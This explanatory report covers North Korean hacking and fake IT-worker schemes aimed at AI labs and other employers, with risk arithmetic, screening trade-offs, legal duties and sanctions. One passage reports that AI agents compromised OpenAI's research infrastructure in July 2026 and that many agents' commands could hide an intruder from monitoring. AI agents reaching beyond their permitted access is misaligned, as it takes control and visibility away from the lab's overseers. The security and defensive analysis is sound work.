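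Proofpoint thinks the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. The emails arrived around the time Reuters reported American plans to limit Chinese access to the technology. The evidence for a Chinese connection is mostly traces of Chinese in the hackers' tools, and Proofpoint could not say with high confidence which state objective the attack served.

In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter had emailed malware to some of its employees' work and personal addresses. The company had learned about the emails in May from an outside source. Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers pretended to be ChatGPT users who needed help, and that the malware could have taken screenshots and stolen data.

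OpenAI said its security controls had kept the emails out of employees' corporate inboxes. This is good evidence that a well-funded lab can stop a simple attack on its own systems, but those controls don't normally cover employees' personal email.

Proofpoint and OpenAI described attacks in the same month by what seems to be the same group. The attacks were quite possibly one campaign, so counting them as two independent attacks on AI researchers would be a mistake.

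In 2025 and 2026, North Korean hackers posed as AI companies, as Starks reported, and their axios malware reached OpenAI. No frontier researcher is known to have opened a fake job offer in either case.

Such a case could have happened without becoming public. Some of the devices that WaterPlum infected may belong to AI researchers. A victim might never notice the infection, and a lab might never learn about malware on an employee's own computer. Proofpoint's case became known because the hackers used email, which security companies monitor. Fake recruiters in Operation Dream Job often move to WhatsApp, where those companies would not see their messages.

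### How small chances add up

Nobody has published a reliable success rate for North Korea's fake job offers, so an estimate of the risk has to start from assumed numbers. Suppose hackers approach AI researchers 1,000 times a year, or about once for each person in Fortune's estimate. Suppose also that each target has a 1 percent chance of running a malicious file, and that each infected device has a 10 percent chance of giving the hackers access to a lab's work systems.

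On average, this would produce ten infected devices and one breach a year. An average of one does not make a breach certain, because some years would have two or three and others none. The chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p × q)ⁿ

Here n is the number of approaches, p is the chance that the target runs the file, and q is the chance that the infected device leads into work systems. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.1, each approach has a 0.001 chance of causing a breach. The chance that all 1,000 approaches fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one breach. If only 1 percent of infected devices lead into work systems, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

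This calculation assumes that the approaches are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another succeeding. In a small field, they almost certainly aren't. The table shows how changing that assumption affects the chance of at least one breach.

| Assumption | If 10% of infected devices lead into work systems | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| All approaches are independent | 63% | 10% |
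| After 200 approaches, a warning cuts the chance of running the file to 0.1% | 24% | 3% |
| Hackers hijack ten victims' accounts and message 20 contacts from each, and each contact has a 10% chance of running the file | 95% | 26% |
| Everyone works at one lab, whose defences stop either every infected device or none | 10% | 1% |

A warning helps a lot if it comes early and people remember it. Hijacked accounts make the attacks more effective because people trust messages from friends. The hijacking example covers only one round, but the hackers could use the new victims' accounts to find more victims.

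In the example with one lab, there is a 10 percent chance that the lab's defences don't work at all. With 1,000 approaches, at least one person will almost certainly run the file, so whether the lab is breached depends on its defences. The hackers would gain almost nothing by sending another 1,000 offers. If the targets were instead spread evenly across five labs, each with its own 10 percent chance of having useless defences, the chance of at least one breach would be about 36 percent.

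Real defences fall between these extremes. A lab's employees mostly use the same login system, but some have more access than others, and a few will have found ways around the rules. It would therefore be most useful to know how a lab's systems treat an infected device, but outsiders usually can't find out.

### From a personal laptop to model weights

Hackers who broke into a researcher's personal computer would get the saved passwords, private messages, contacts and any work documents on it. If the researcher had used it to log in to work, the hackers might also get into a work account with a stolen session cookie. This would be much harder if the lab accepted logins only from its own laptops.

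An infected work laptop would be more valuable, because the hackers could see whatever the researcher sees, such as code, experimental results and internal discussions. Chen and a colleague, for example, keep a spreadsheet of about 300 research projects at OpenAI and rank them every month or two. Hackers could copy it with a few screenshots. Chen says OpenAI uses more computing power to explore ideas than to train the models it releases, and a competitor with the spreadsheet could avoid some of the ideas that failed.

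Model weights are usually harder to steal. They are stored on servers, and a lab can let researchers run experiments on a model without letting them copy the files. The hackers would need an account with permission to read the weights or a security flaw that let them bypass the permissions. They would then have to get the very large files out of the lab without anyone stopping the transfer.

Some models have extra protection even inside a lab. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI required its researchers to run its Astra model in higher-security environments, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the restrictions applied only to Astra and that some of the computing power was redirected to work on other models. A hacker with access to a researcher's laptop would probably have found those other models easier to reach.

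A lab's internal defences can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. No outside hacker was responsible, and OpenAI does not say that the agents copied any weights. But a hacker with a researcher's login and a capable agent might get past a lab's defences too.

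Researchers' growing use of agents could also make an intruder harder to notice. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of work for every day of human work, and some researchers ran four or more agents at once. A person can't read every command that several agents issue, so an intruder's might not stand out. Automated monitoring may still catch the hacker's commands, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July incident.

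The 63 percent in the worked example is the chance that hackers get into work systems, which is much higher than the chance that they steal a model. If one in 20 of those breaches led to the theft of the model's weights, the chance of such a theft in a year would be about 5 percent. Hackers could take the researcher's code, messages and contacts without reaching the weights.

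## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Limiting what a new employee or an infected laptop can access is probably the most dependable defence against both schemes, because it helps even when nobody notices the attacker. Identity checks and monitoring catch some IT workers, but paid facilitators can get round most of these measures, and strict versions also flag honest people. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases and official advice rather than counts of how many attackers each defence stopped.

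### Checking documents and faces

An employer that checks a driving licence learns whether it looks right and whether its details match a real person. IT workers can pass both checks with a stolen identity and a new photograph. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* describes them using AI to replace the pictures in stolen identity documents. *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, the security company Huntress' account of its 2026 investigations, describes a case in which every identification number was valid and only the face was wrong. The analysts could tell because police had published a mugshot of someone with the same name and date of birth.

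The FBI suggests that employers verify identity with E-Verify (a US government service that compares a new employee's details with official records), a passport, several forms of identification, or a live check. It says only that these measures can "raise friction" for IT workers. An IT worker who uses a real American's identity can pass E-Verify, just as they can pass a background check.

North Korean IT workers now pay Americans to appear on camera for them in live checks, which suggests that the checks stop some workers who have no such help. A live check is more useful if the employer keeps the picture and compares it with whoever attends the interviews and whoever later does the job.

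References are worth checking too, but not through the phone numbers the applicant supplies. In *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud*, Fisch, Junck and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advise employers to contact former employers and universities directly. This defeats a cell whose members vouch for one another. It works less well against a borrowed identity, because the real person may have held the jobs listed.

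Some recruiters use a cheaper test. Gerut (2025) reports advice to ask applicants to insult Kim Jong Un, on the theory that a North Korean agent would be visibly flustered. The question may unsettle an IT worker who does his own interviews, particularly if his boss will watch the recording, but it wouldn't expose a stand-in from Iran or Texas who interviews for him. Asking only applicants who look Korean would also be discriminatory. Questions about where applicants claim to live, like the one Nisos asked about an invented hurricane, are less odd, and it is just as hard to script answers to them.

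### Meeting in person and controlling the laptop

An in-person meeting forces the North Korean team to find someone who can travel, looks like the photograph and can talk about the work. Fisch and colleagues recommend at least one such meeting before employment. A company that meets only its finalists pays for a few flights or train tickets per job.

Facilitators already attend fingerprinting and drug tests in place of IT workers, and the eleven governments warn that proxies also meet clients. A single in-person meeting therefore works best if a future colleague attends, asks technical questions, and then sees the same person on video every week, because a stand-in would need most of the skills the job requires.

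The next chance to stop a fake worker comes when the company ships the laptop. In July 2025 the FBI told employers to send equipment only to the address on the worker's identity documents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. This blocks the late changes of address that often send laptops to laptop farms, but it inconveniences honest people who have moved since they got their licence. It fails if the forged licence shows the facilitator's address, or if somebody collects the laptop and takes it elsewhere.

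One of the laptops Huntress examined seems to have moved this way. It had probably reached its destination by 27 July 2026. On 31 July it spent hours connected to a travel router, a small portable device that provides an internet connection, and then joined a home network called "Pickle_Rick". A location check that day might have found a problem even if a check on delivery had not.

Employers can also require a hardware login key, a small device that the user has to plug in or touch. An IT worker abroad then needs the facilitator to keep the key and perhaps touch it every morning, which is a nuisance with 20 laptops but quite manageable with two.

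### Giving new staff less access

Access limits are valuable because, unlike all of these checks, they don't depend on spotting an impostor. Fisch and colleagues advise giving new staff only the access their role needs, and ideally making it provisional until the company has fully verified who they are. The open files that Material Security found show how much a new employee's account can reach on the first day without such limits.

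Limiting access slows work, because an engineer who has to ask for each code repository interrupts other people and takes longer to become useful. The protection also weakens with time. Kim Kwang Jin had worked remotely for a company in Atlanta for well over a year before he allegedly stole its cryptocurrency, so a three-month probation would not have stopped him. For its most valuable systems, such as those that hold money or model weights, a company needs a lasting rule that no one can move or copy things alone.

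### Five cases from 2026

Huntress, which monitors computers and accounts for other organisations, concluded that five people it investigated in 2026 were probably North Korean IT workers. Their jobs ranged from IT to sales and healthcare. Four were already under suspicion, so the cases are better evidence that monitoring can confirm a suspicion than that it can find someone nobody suspects.

Three of the five worked in healthcare for an Australian organisation and claimed to be Chinese. Analysts reviewed six months of their account logs and found that they had connected through Astrill, a VPN that investigators associate with North Korean IT workers, and through other services that hide a user's location. Less than half of their activity fell within expected working hours, and it peaked at midnight UTC. That is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang, but also 8 a.m. in Beijing and mid-morning in Sydney, so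 the peak alone would prove very little.

The identity documents were much harder to explain away. Two of the workers supplied passports issued in Shenzhen a day apart and gave addresses on the same street. Metadata in the image files showed that all the photographs were taken with the same model of iPhone, with its clock set to UTC+3. That matches Moscow, among other places, but not China or Australia. The two passport photographs were taken eight minutes apart. Both workers also seem to have sent pictures of the back of the same identity card, since both pictures show the same damage. Their electricity bills linked to a power company in Arizona and contained invented words such as "dlutter".

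Each set of documents looked plausible at first glance. Most of the evidence against them came from comparing the two sets, which an employer can do only if it keeps the files and someone looks at them together.

Another security vendor had warned a financial services company about the fourth worker, who had just joined it. The worker's laptop connected to the "Pickle_Rick" wireless network shortly before 5 p.m. UTC on 31 July. Just over four hours later, someone attached a PiKVM, a small device that lets a person control a computer over the internet. Soon afterwards the laptop switched to a cable and never used wireless again, perhaps because it was now in a laptop farm.

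Windows records the name of a device that someone plugs in, even a box like this. Huntress found those records even though it installed its own software about a week later. It also found a video capture card, which can feed any video into a Zoom call as if it came from a webcam. The employee's profile picture was an altered photograph of someone else, taken from GitHub. The company said the employee had been reluctant to appear on camera and had refused to show the room.

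Huntress then searched other customers' computers for the same two devices and found the fifth worker, a sales and marketing employee who had started 13 days earlier. This was the only one of the five that monitoring found without a tip. Huntress doesn't say how many honest employees' computers the search also turned up, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the method because technicians and hobbyists use these devices too. A search for two product names will also miss workers who use a different product.

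### "Identity in depth" and the arithmetic of false alarms

The FBI calls combining such clues "identity in depth". The idea comes from computer security, where several imperfect barriers protect a system better than a single trusted one. An employer keeps checking identity throughout employment and looks for signs that might each be innocent but are suspicious together. Departments need to share what they notice, because human resources may know only that someone has changed bank accounts three times, the IT department only that the person is using an unfamiliar device, and a manager only that the person's camera is always broken.

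Employers need more than one sign to identify a North Korean IT worker, because many honest remote staff also use a VPN, work odd hours or dislike being on camera. When impostors are rare, even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag honest people.

Suppose a screen catches 90 percent of impostors and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. These rates are invented and optimistic. The table shows the results for 10,000 applicants.

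| Impostors among 10,000 applicants | Impostors flagged | Honest applicants flagged | Share of flagged people who are impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |

The screen is equally accurate in every row. An employer that rejected everyone the screen flagged would turn away about 55 honest applicants for each impostor if there were ten impostors, but most of its rejections would be correct if there were a thousand. A strict screen is therefore much better suited to a remote engineering job that attracts the applicants Sam Rubin described to Axios than to a company's existing staff, among whom North Korean IT workers are probably very rare.

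The employer can then apply a second test with the same accuracy only to the people the first one flagged. In the case with ten impostors, this leaves about 8 impostors and 25 honest people, so roughly a quarter of those still flagged are impostors. A third test leaves about 7 impostors and one honest person. The employer has missed about three of the ten impostors, but it has good grounds to investigate everyone still flagged.

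Combining tests works only if honest people fail them for unrelated reasons. An honest engineer visiting family abroad may trigger the VPN, working-hours and location alarms at once. If half of the honest people who fail the first test also fail the second, about 250 honest people are still flagged, and only 3 percent of everyone flagged are impostors. An unfamiliar device and a reused identity card are together stronger evidence than two signs that someone is in another time zone.

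Few vendors publish the accuracy of their own tests. DTEX's *i³ Threat Advisory* rates one, an alert for employees who open an unusual number of bank or cryptocurrency accounts, often more than five in under 60 days. DTEX rates the alert "moderate" for both recall (the share of impostors it catches) and precision (the share of flagged people who are impostors). An alert with those ratings is reason to look more closely at someone, but not to dismiss them.

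How an employer responds to a flag matters as much as how accurate the flagging is. If each of the roughly 500 flags in the first row led to a half-hour video call, the calls would take about 250 hours. That is a lot of time, but honest applicants who were flagged would still have a chance at the job.

### What employers owe, and to whom

The FBI warns that aggressive measures against North Korean IT workers carry "unusually high risks" of false positives that harm legitimate employees and filter out qualified applicants. It also advises against relying on lists of banned names. The name on an IT worker's application often belongs to a victim of identity theft, who may later apply for a job themselves.

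American law limits how employers can screen. Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, explain in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employment decisions based on race or national origin, while immigration law bars discrimination by citizenship status. They advise employers to apply the same checks to everyone in similar roles and to act on objective signs, such as a mismatched document, rather than an accent or surname. The three workers at the Australian organisation had claimed to be Chinese. A company that responded by scrutinising Chinese applicants more closely would mostly burden honest engineers and could break the law.

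Some of the official advice is risky for the same reason. The FBI suggests requiring a US passport, but Welling and colleagues warn employers not to insist on particular documents, or on more documents than the rules require, when verifying a new employee's right to work in the United States. Many people who can legally work there have no US passport. Monitoring also raises privacy questions, and Fisch and colleagues recommend employment contracts that let the company audit how staff use its systems.

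Paying a North Korean IT worker can break sanctions law even if the employer did not know who he was. The U.S. Treasury can impose civil penalties on a "strict liability" basis, without showing that the company knew. But Fisch and colleagues, from a law firm, found that by mid-2026 neither the Treasury nor the Justice Department had brought an enforcement action against a company for unknowingly hiring one. This is notable because law firms earn money from worried employers. Officials have described such companies as victims. Fisch and colleagues do warn that a company with a poor compliance programme could face criminal liability.

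Once a company suspects that a worker is North Korean, it may face conflicting legal duties over his final wages. State law may require it to pay them promptly, while sanctions law generally forbids paying him at all if the suspicion is correct. If the company withholds the money and turns out to be wrong, it has accused an innocent employee and kept their wages. Welling and colleagues suggest taking legal advice before paying, and perhaps holding the money in a blocked or escrow account. They also warn that a worker may present an extortion demand as a request for severance pay.

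Welling and colleagues expect dismissed IT workers to apply again under new names, with résumés that draw on what they learned about the company's systems. An employer can look for delivery addresses, bank details and work samples that it has seen before. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that the FBI has also seen facilitators make in-person threats against companies that removed IT workers' accounts.

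### What an engineer can do about an offer

When an engineer receives a job offer, the employer may be the impostor. The safest first step, before opening any file, is to find the company's phone number or careers page independently and ask whether the recruiter sent the message. Confirming that the recruiter exists isn't enough, because the hackers in Operation Dream Job copied real recruiters' profiles.

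A friend at the company can help, but the engineer should speak to them live and get an answer to a personal question, such as one about last week's dinner. FaceStealer's hackers wrote from hijacked accounts and played recordings of people's faces, and neither method would let them answer such a question. Confirmation is harder when the supposed employer is a little-known start-up, because the hackers may control its website, phone number and other "employees". An investor or former colleague of the founders, whom the engineer finds independently, would be a better source.

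An engineer who is given a coding test should run it only on an isolated machine, such as a spare computer, a rented cloud machine or a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one). The machine should hold no saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets or work files, and the engineer should wipe or delete it afterwards. Any malware in the test may still run, but it will find almost nothing to steal. The protection is lost if the engineer logs in to email or GitHub on that machine, or shares folders between it and their main computer.

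AI coding assistants should run on the isolated machine too. CrowdStrike (2026) found that Famous Chollima had used trusted AI development tools as a means of attack. An assistant that can read files and run commands might run something in a test project that a careful developer would not.

Keeping the whole job search off work devices helps protect the employer from attacks like Operation Dream Job, in which hackers tried hard to get their targets to open files at work. But it shifts the danger to the engineer's personal computer, which may hold their savings and a way into work accounts. A cheap laptop used only for the job search is safer. The employer can help by refusing logins from computers it doesn't manage.

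Hardware login keys also help the engineer. A modern key checks the website's address before it responds, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password or a convincing fake login page. The key doesn't help once malware controls a logged-in computer or a thief has copied a session cookie, and it can't protect the recovery phrase of a cryptocurrency wallet.

### Why people hide a job search

Much of this advice requires people to disclose something they prefer to keep secret. A researcher may fear that a manager who hears about an interview will pass them over for a promotion or move them off a confidential project. Someone who hopes to use a rival's offer to negotiate a raise has reason to say nothing until the offer is firm. Genuine recruiters for senior jobs also ask for discretion, so a fake recruiter's request for secrecy sounds normal.

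Secrecy also helps the hackers after the target opens the file. If the file seems to do something strange, the target can't report it without admitting both the mistake and the job search. Some people will wait a few days, hoping nothing is wrong, while the hackers use the stolen passwords.

To make it easier for researchers to ask for help, a lab's security team could offer to check recruiters and open suspicious files, with a written promise not to tell managers who asked. The promise would need an exception, stated in advance, for anyone who seems to be taking the lab's secrets. Many researchers might still not trust their employer with this, so an outside security firm could do the checking and report only the details of the attack.

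The lab could also give every researcher an isolated machine for running unfamiliar code. Because everyone would have one, it wouldn't be a sign that someone wants to leave. Each machine would cost little compared with a frontier researcher's salary.

Fake recruiters also impersonate labs. Each lab could publish a way to confirm that a recruiter is real and promise not to tell the candidate's current employer. Labs could also run their coding tests in a web browser and say publicly that they never ask candidates to install anything. A request to download a project would then be a clear warning sign to candidates who think they are talking to that lab. These measures would not stop every attack, and they depend on trust, because punishing one researcher for reporting a fake offer would probably be enough to stop the rest from reporting them.

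### Did prosecutions and sanctions shrink the schemes?

On 12 March 2026 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned six people and two companies based in North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Spain for their part in the worker scheme. The main target was Amnokgang, a North Korean company that manages teams of IT workers abroad and also buys and sells military technology. Such sanctions freeze any property the targets have in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. Foreign banks that knowingly handle significant transactions for them risk losing access to the American banking system.

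An employer will rarely catch a North Korean IT worker by checking its payroll against the sanctions list, because applicants don't disclose that they work for a sanctioned company such as Amnokgang. Sanctions are more of a problem for the people who move the money, because they need banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to accept their business.

On 28 October the Treasury sanctioned ten more people and another organisation. One of the people was Vitold Obertas, a Russian accused of laundering money for Amnokgang. The amount is unclear. The Record reports at least $3.5 million since January 2025 (Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026), which summarises the Treasury's announcement, gives nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency conversions and at least $1.25 million in other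 transactions. The period began more than a year before the March sanctions, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether Amnokgang carried on after them.

Another North Korean company, Alis, is a better test because the United States sanctioned it in 2024. The Treasury says that a second Russian, Ilya Boykov, has converted about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency in support of Alis since 2024, and that the leader of an IT worker team has transferred nearly $500,000. Greig identifies the team leader as a senior Alis employee. Unless nearly all of this happened in the first months of 2024, Alis kept earning after the sanctions.

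Prosecutors had charged more than 40 people over remote worker schemes by mid-2026, according to Fisch and colleagues. In September agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The Justice Department announced the raids in October, along with charges against two Americans, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena, accused of helping North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies. The two allegedly hosted laptops from 2019 to 2026, which would mean they continued for months after a judge sent Christina Chapman to prison for doing the same.

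The raids suggest that laptop farms have become smaller. In 2025 agents searched nearly 30 farms and took about 200 computers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions*. That is about seven per farm, compared with fewer than five devices per home in Texas. The comparison is rough because the Texas total includes devices other than laptops and some of the homes may not have been farms. But it is consistent with the FBI's view that farms have become smaller and more scattered in response to earlier losses.

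There is no good evidence that the scheme has shrunk. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that Famous Chollima's activity more than doubled in 2025, despite large raids and guilty pleas that year, and said in June 2026 that the worker schemes were accelerating. Better detection could explain part of that growth, and the scheme might have grown faster without enforcement. So far, the people running the scheme appear to have adapted, though enforcement has probably made each job less profitable because teams now pay outsiders for tasks they used to do themselves.

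Pressure from the countries where IT workers live may affect them more directly. In September 2026 the MSMT reported that China had increased its surveillance of the workers after several alarming incidents, including the April 2025 arrest of one worker for allegedly stealing Chinese military secrets. By that July, IT workers were having trouble entering China (Greig, 2026, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*). Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger who supplied the workers with identity documents, and Argentina froze assets linked to a woman accused of laundering their pay.

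North Korea also found ways round some of this. One company leased a building in Sinuiju, on the North Korean side of the border, where its workers could use the Chinese internet without entering China. In Laos, surveillance in the capital led another group to move to Vang Vieng, a provincial town.
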